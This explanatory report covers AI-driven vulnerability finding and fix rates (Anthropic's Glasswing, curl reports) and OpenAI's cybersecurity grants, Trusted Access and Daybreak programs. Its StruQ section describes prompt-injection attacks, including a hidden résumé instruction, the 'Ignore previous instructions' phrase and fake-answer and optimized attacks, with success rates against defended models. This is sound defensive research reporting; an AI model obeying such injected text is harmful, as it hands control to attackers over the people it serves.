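Figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) imply that maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The paper adds that Anthropic recorded 11,813 new findings after 8 September but only 15 new fixes.

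The true fix rate is probably higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the count with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, about 12% of those reported, which still left most without a fix. The ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. More than 4,600 of its entries were less than two months old, so many maintainers may have had little time to respond. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

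Much of the delay came before anyone could write a patch. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, leaving them to check the reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, according to Poireault. An expert may need hours or days to review a plausible report that a model can produce in seconds.

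Large companies did much better. In an earlier update, Anthropic said that one Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. Anthropic is a vendor and chose these examples itself, but *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found a similar pattern in data on all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Firms with access to Mythos more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

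In Mosk's data, the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited did not change. So the firms found many more flaws without giving attackers more to use, but there is no sign yet that the firms suffered fewer attacks. The comparison also has a weakness, since American firms differ from Chinese and Russian ones in more ways than their access to one model.

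Early access seems to have helped firms that could already handle large numbers of vulnerability reports, while many open-source maintainers could not keep up. OpenAI's 2023 list covered both finding and fixing flaws, but only the cash part of a grant could have paid for maintainers' time to check a model's work.

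## What was funded, and how the program changed by 2026

### Applications and awards

OpenAI says the program received over 600 applications in its first year. By March 2025, it had reviewed more than a thousand and funded 28 projects, fewer than 3% of those reviewed. The success rate for the earlier democratic-input grants was about 1%. In the July 2026 copy of the application form, OpenAI refers to "thousands of applications in previous rounds". Either many more arrived after March 2025, or OpenAI had reviewed only some of those it had received by then.

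OpenAI's progress reports don't include grant sizes, the split between cash and credits, or the total the company had spent. If the 28 projects had shared the original $1 million equally, each would have received about $35,700.

The size of the fund is uncertain. In the launch post, OpenAI counted API credits toward the $1 million. But in June 2024, OpenAI's Matt Knight said on the OpenSSF podcast that the company was giving out "a million dollars in cash incentives plus API credits", which suggests the credits were in addition to the million. OpenAI may have enlarged the fund, or Knight may have described it loosely at the end of an interview.

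Tax records do not settle the question. Grantable's page on the OpenAI nonprofit's 2024 filing shows 22 grants worth $7.61 million, but that total covers all the nonprofit's giving, and the example grants Grantable lists belong to other programs. The legal notice on the cybersecurity application form names a different entity, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, so the money may not have passed through the nonprofit.

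### The eight named projects

In June 2024, OpenAI described eight of the projects it had funded:

| Grantee | Project | Closest idea on the 2023 list |
|---|---|---|
| Boston University | Improve language models at detecting and fixing flaws in code | Identify security issues in source code; patch automatically |
| Mithril Security | Run AI models on GPUs without exposing users' data to the provider | Confidential computing on GPUs |
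| UC Santa Cruz | Build agents that respond to network intruders on their own | Train defensive agents; automate triage |
| CoGuard | Detect errors in software configuration | Software that is secure by default |
| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro | Teach investigators, journalists and students to use language models | Help end users adopt good security habits |
| UC Berkeley | Defend language models against prompt injection | None |
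| Dartmouth | Stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data | None |
| MIT | Automate red-teaming; test AI agents in hacking contests | None |

The first three projects closely match the launch list. Mithril, a security company, built open-source tools that run a model inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a machine that relies on a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Mithril published its code and a description of the design, as the program's rules encouraged. The Santa Cruz group planned to compare agents built on general-purpose AI models with agents that learn by trial and error, then see how the two could work together.

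The Berkeley and Dartmouth projects aim to protect AI models themselves, a goal that the 2023 list barely covered. The Dartmouth group studies attacks in which someone questions a model repeatedly to piece together private data from its training. Defenses usually make the model less accurate or slower to train, and the group wanted to avoid both.

The MIT project is an exception among the funded work because red-teaming, or attacking a system to test it, is a form of the offensive security that the program excluded. An applicant who took the exclusion literally would not have proposed such a project. OpenAI may have seen it as a way to measure what AI agents can do, one of the program's three aims, but it did not explain the choice.

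None of the eight projects is described as detecting social engineering or doing forensics, although both were on the list. Bernadett-Shapiro's training for people who investigate atrocity crimes came closest to forensics. OpenAI left at least 20 of the 28 projects unnamed, and some of those may cover the missing topics.

OpenAI also gave many security professionals free accounts for ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of its chatbot. It planned to offer the business versions too, starting with a research and education network in Uganda. Defenders were already using ChatGPT to translate log entries into plain language, write small analysis programs and summarize incidents under time pressure. Unlike the grants, which paid for research, the accounts gave defenders access to an existing product. OpenAI put much more money into this approach after 2025.

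### Boston University's test of code analysis

Three of the Boston University researchers whom OpenAI named also helped test whether language models could find flaws in code. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) thank the Red Hat Collaboratory and the US National Science Foundation for their support but do not mention OpenAI, so there is no basis for crediting the study to the grant.

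The test, SecLLMHolmes, consists of 228 pieces of code. The researchers wrote 48 of them, covering eight dangerous types of flaw at three levels of difficulty. Another 30 came from real flaws in four open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The other 150 are code altered to check whether superficial changes would mislead a model. The handwritten and real examples come in pairs, one with the flaw and one with the fix, so a model that labels everything vulnerable gets half of them right. All the real flaws became public in 2023, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

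Ullah and colleagues gave the code to eight models. With the best prompt, GPT-4 correctly judged all 16 easy handwritten examples and 14 of the 16 hard ones. On these examples alone, GPT-4 would have looked nearly ready for use.

This performance was fragile when the code was altered. Renaming functions or variables, or adding a library function, led GPT-4 to a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Google's PaLM2 in 26%. For instance, GPT-4 called code vulnerable once it contained strcat, a C function that programmers often misuse, even though the code used it safely. The real examples were even harder. Every model got several wrong, and the models often reported a flaw in code where the maintainers had already fixed it.

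The sample of 15 real flaws is small, and GPT-4 helped grade the models' explanations. The researchers checked 100 of those grades by hand and found seven wrong. Neither weakness is large enough to change the conclusion that the 2023 models performed poorly.

Later systems did much better. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it had used its own models to find vulnerabilities in open-source software. That August, the systems in DARPA's final found most of the planted flaws, with some help from fuzzers. False alarms have been slower to disappear, judging by the reports Anthropic sent to curl's maintainer in 2026.

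### Berkeley's defense against prompt injection

The Berkeley project is relevant to the rest of the program because prompt injection threatens phishing detectors and other tools that read hostile text. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI among nine funders but does not name the grant program, so the grant probably paid for at most part of this work.

An application usually combines the developer's instruction and outside data into one text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. A job applicant could hide a line in a résumé telling the model to ignore everything else and give the top score. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, and the most robust fix was to send the command and the data separately.

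StruQ applies that separation to language models. A front end puts reserved markers before the instruction and before the data, and deletes any copies of the markers from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them. The researchers then trained the model to obey only the instruction that follows the instruction marker. They planted a second instruction in the data of up to half the training examples, and paired each of those examples with an answer that followed only the original instruction.

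They tested the method on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, with 208 tasks. An attack succeeded if the model obeyed a planted command, usually to print the word "Hacked!":

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake answer followed by a new instruction | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
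| Text refined by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimized using the model's internal values | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The defense barely changed the quality of the models' responses. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, Llama's win rate went from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's from 80.0% to 78.7%. Without the defense, adding a sentence to the prompt that warned Llama not to follow instructions in the data lowered the success rate of the fake-answer attack only from 96% to 83%.

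The two attacks that still worked take over a hundred times as much computing as the others, and one of them needs access to the model's internals, which companies like OpenAI keep secret. The other uses a second language model, doesn't need that access, and makes only about 100 attempts per target. It still fooled the defended Mistral in 36% of cases, far too often for a tool that regularly reads hostile email. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that StruQ is not fully secure. It also doesn't suit chatbots, whose users are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions.

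A few months after the first version of StruQ, another group proposed an "instruction hierarchy" with more levels, in which the developer's rules outrank the user's requests and both outrank text from outside tools. OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues consider the hierarchy a generalization of their own scheme, but the resemblance is not evidence enough to conclude that OpenAI got the idea from Berkeley.

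### The priorities of March 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI said it was seeking "a wider range of projects", but the list it published was shorter, with five priorities in place of sixteen ideas:

| Priority in 2025 | Relation to the 2023 list |
|---|---|
| Software patching: use AI to detect and patch vulnerabilities | Combines two earlier ideas |
| Model privacy: keep private training data from leaking | New |
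| Detection and response against advanced persistent threats | Narrows earlier ideas on triage and defensive agents |
| Security integration: make AI work accurately and reliably with security tools | New as a separate topic |
| Agentic security: help AI agents withstand sophisticated attacks | New |

Advanced persistent threats are skilled intruders, often working for a government, who stay in a network for months. AI agents are models that carry out tasks with some independence, for example by browsing the web or running programs.

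Model privacy and agentic security continue the work at Dartmouth and Berkeley, but they are also problems that OpenAI had to solve for itself. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was developing defenses against prompt injection for two new products, Operator, a browsing agent, and deep research, a research agent. Every company that builds agents needs such defenses, so the research could still serve the public, but it was closer to OpenAI's own business than research on honeypots or safer programming languages.

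Social engineering, forensics, memory-safe languages and help for end users were not among the priorities. OpenAI did not rule them out, though an applicant with such a project could reasonably have expected a lower chance of funding.

The announcement also introduced microgrants, API credits for researchers who want to try out an idea quickly. OpenAI did not specify the amount. Credits suit this purpose because a short experiment may need thousands of calls to a model and little else.

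### Trusted Access and the $10 million

OpenAI changed the program's direction on 5 February 2026, when it announced GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. According to Grantable's copy of the program page, OpenAI added a note that day saying it was "evolving" the program "to focus on large-scale deployment of our models". That sentence is not in OpenAI's own announcement, where OpenAI wrote of "scaling" the program. The note is probably genuine, because its date, model and sum of money match the announcement, but Grantable's copy is second-hand.

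One of the announcement's two parts was Trusted Access for Cyber, the scheme for vetted users. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and uses automated monitors to detect suspicious activity. Both can hinder honest defenders, so under the scheme OpenAI relies more on who the user is. Researchers who need an even more permissive model can apply to an invitation-only program. Nobody may use the models to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorization.

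The other part was $10 million in API credits, awarded through the Cybersecurity Grant Program. This was ten times the original fund but included no cash. In 2023, an adult with a good idea and no institutional backing had been a plausible applicant. OpenAI now wanted teams that had a "proven track record" of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure and could do more of that work with a better model.

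There is a good case for this change. By 2026 the models could find flaws faster than maintainers could deal with them, and a team that has fixed many vulnerabilities knows how to check a report and write a patch that a project will accept. But selecting teams by track record favors companies that already have staff and customers.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) named four initial recipients, all established firms. Socket and Semgrep check the third-party components that programmers build into their software. Calif and Trail of Bits use both AI models and human experts in vulnerability research. Knight had praised Semgrep's code scanner on the podcast two years earlier. OpenAI did not say how much each firm received.

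The same post lists 17 organizations that had joined Trusted Access, including Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco, Nvidia and CrowdStrike. OpenAI does not describe them as grant recipients. OpenAI had also given a specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to government AI institutes in the United States and Britain so they could test its capabilities and safeguards. This served the 2023 aim of measuring capabilities, though not through a grant.

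Research grants did not necessarily end, since the OpenAI application form copied in July 2026 still offered them as an option.

### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

OpenAI's largest offer came outside the grant program. In May 2026 it launched Daybreak, a service that gives approved defenders its models and its coding assistant, Codex, for security work. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026) reports that the company split the service into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models for common defensive tasks, while Daybreak Red offers specialized models for more sensitive work, including red-teaming and checking whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. OpenAI was thus selling vetted customers help with work that its grant rules would have excluded.

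On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI committed $1 billion and wanted defenders to use it within six months, by early March 2027. The initiative gives priority to water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It started in the United States, and OpenAI expected to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

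The announcement does not mention the Cybersecurity Grant Program. Applicants use a separate form, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, and applying does not guarantee funding or access to a model. Grantees were supposed to produce something others could use, such as a tool or a dataset, whereas a water utility with Daybreak credits is meant to secure its own systems.

OpenAI had tried this on a small scale. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help. By OpenAI's account, teams used the support to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm that the patches worked while water service continued. OpenAI did not say how many flaws they fixed.

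OpenAI also recognized that access alone would not be enough, so it set up a pilot that combines Daybreak with training and hands-on assistance. Its partner in the pilot is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies. OpenAI did not say how many organizations would take part at first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

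### What subsidized access is worth

The $1 billion Daybreak pledge is, as Help Net Security put it, "credit against OpenAI's own products", so calling it a thousand times the size of the 2023 fund is misleading. OpenAI's announcement is less clear about what the pledge covers. One passage includes training, technical support and partnerships in the billion, while another applies the whole sum to subsidized access.

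A dollar of credit is a dollar at OpenAI's list price, which the company sets itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computing behind $10,000 worth of use costs OpenAI $4,000:

| Form of support | Net cost to OpenAI | Recipient pays | Recipient can spend it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in cash | $10,000 | Nothing | Anything the grant allows, including staff |
| $10,000 in free credits, fully used | $4,000 | Nothing | OpenAI's models |
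| $10,000 in free credits, never used | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10,000 worth of use at half price | A gain of $1,000 | $5,000 | OpenAI's models |

A week after the $1 billion pledge, OpenAI offered verified government bodies Daybreak Blue at 50% off its standard commercial price. If discounts like this count toward the pledge, part of it could bring in money. For half-price discounts to total $1 billion, customers would have to spend $1 billion themselves.

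The true cost could also be higher than in the example. When computing capacity is short, every free request displaces one a customer would have paid for, so OpenAI could lose close to the list price.

Credits are almost as good as cash to a security firm that already pays for OpenAI's models, because it can use them to cut its bill and spend the savings on staff. They are worth less to a small water utility with no security team, which has no such bill to cut. If the $1 billion in credits were divided equally among the 2,000 organizations and workspaces that already had Daybreak in September, each would get $500,000. Few small utilities could use that much in six months, because someone on the staff still has to check each finding and install the fix without interrupting the water supply.
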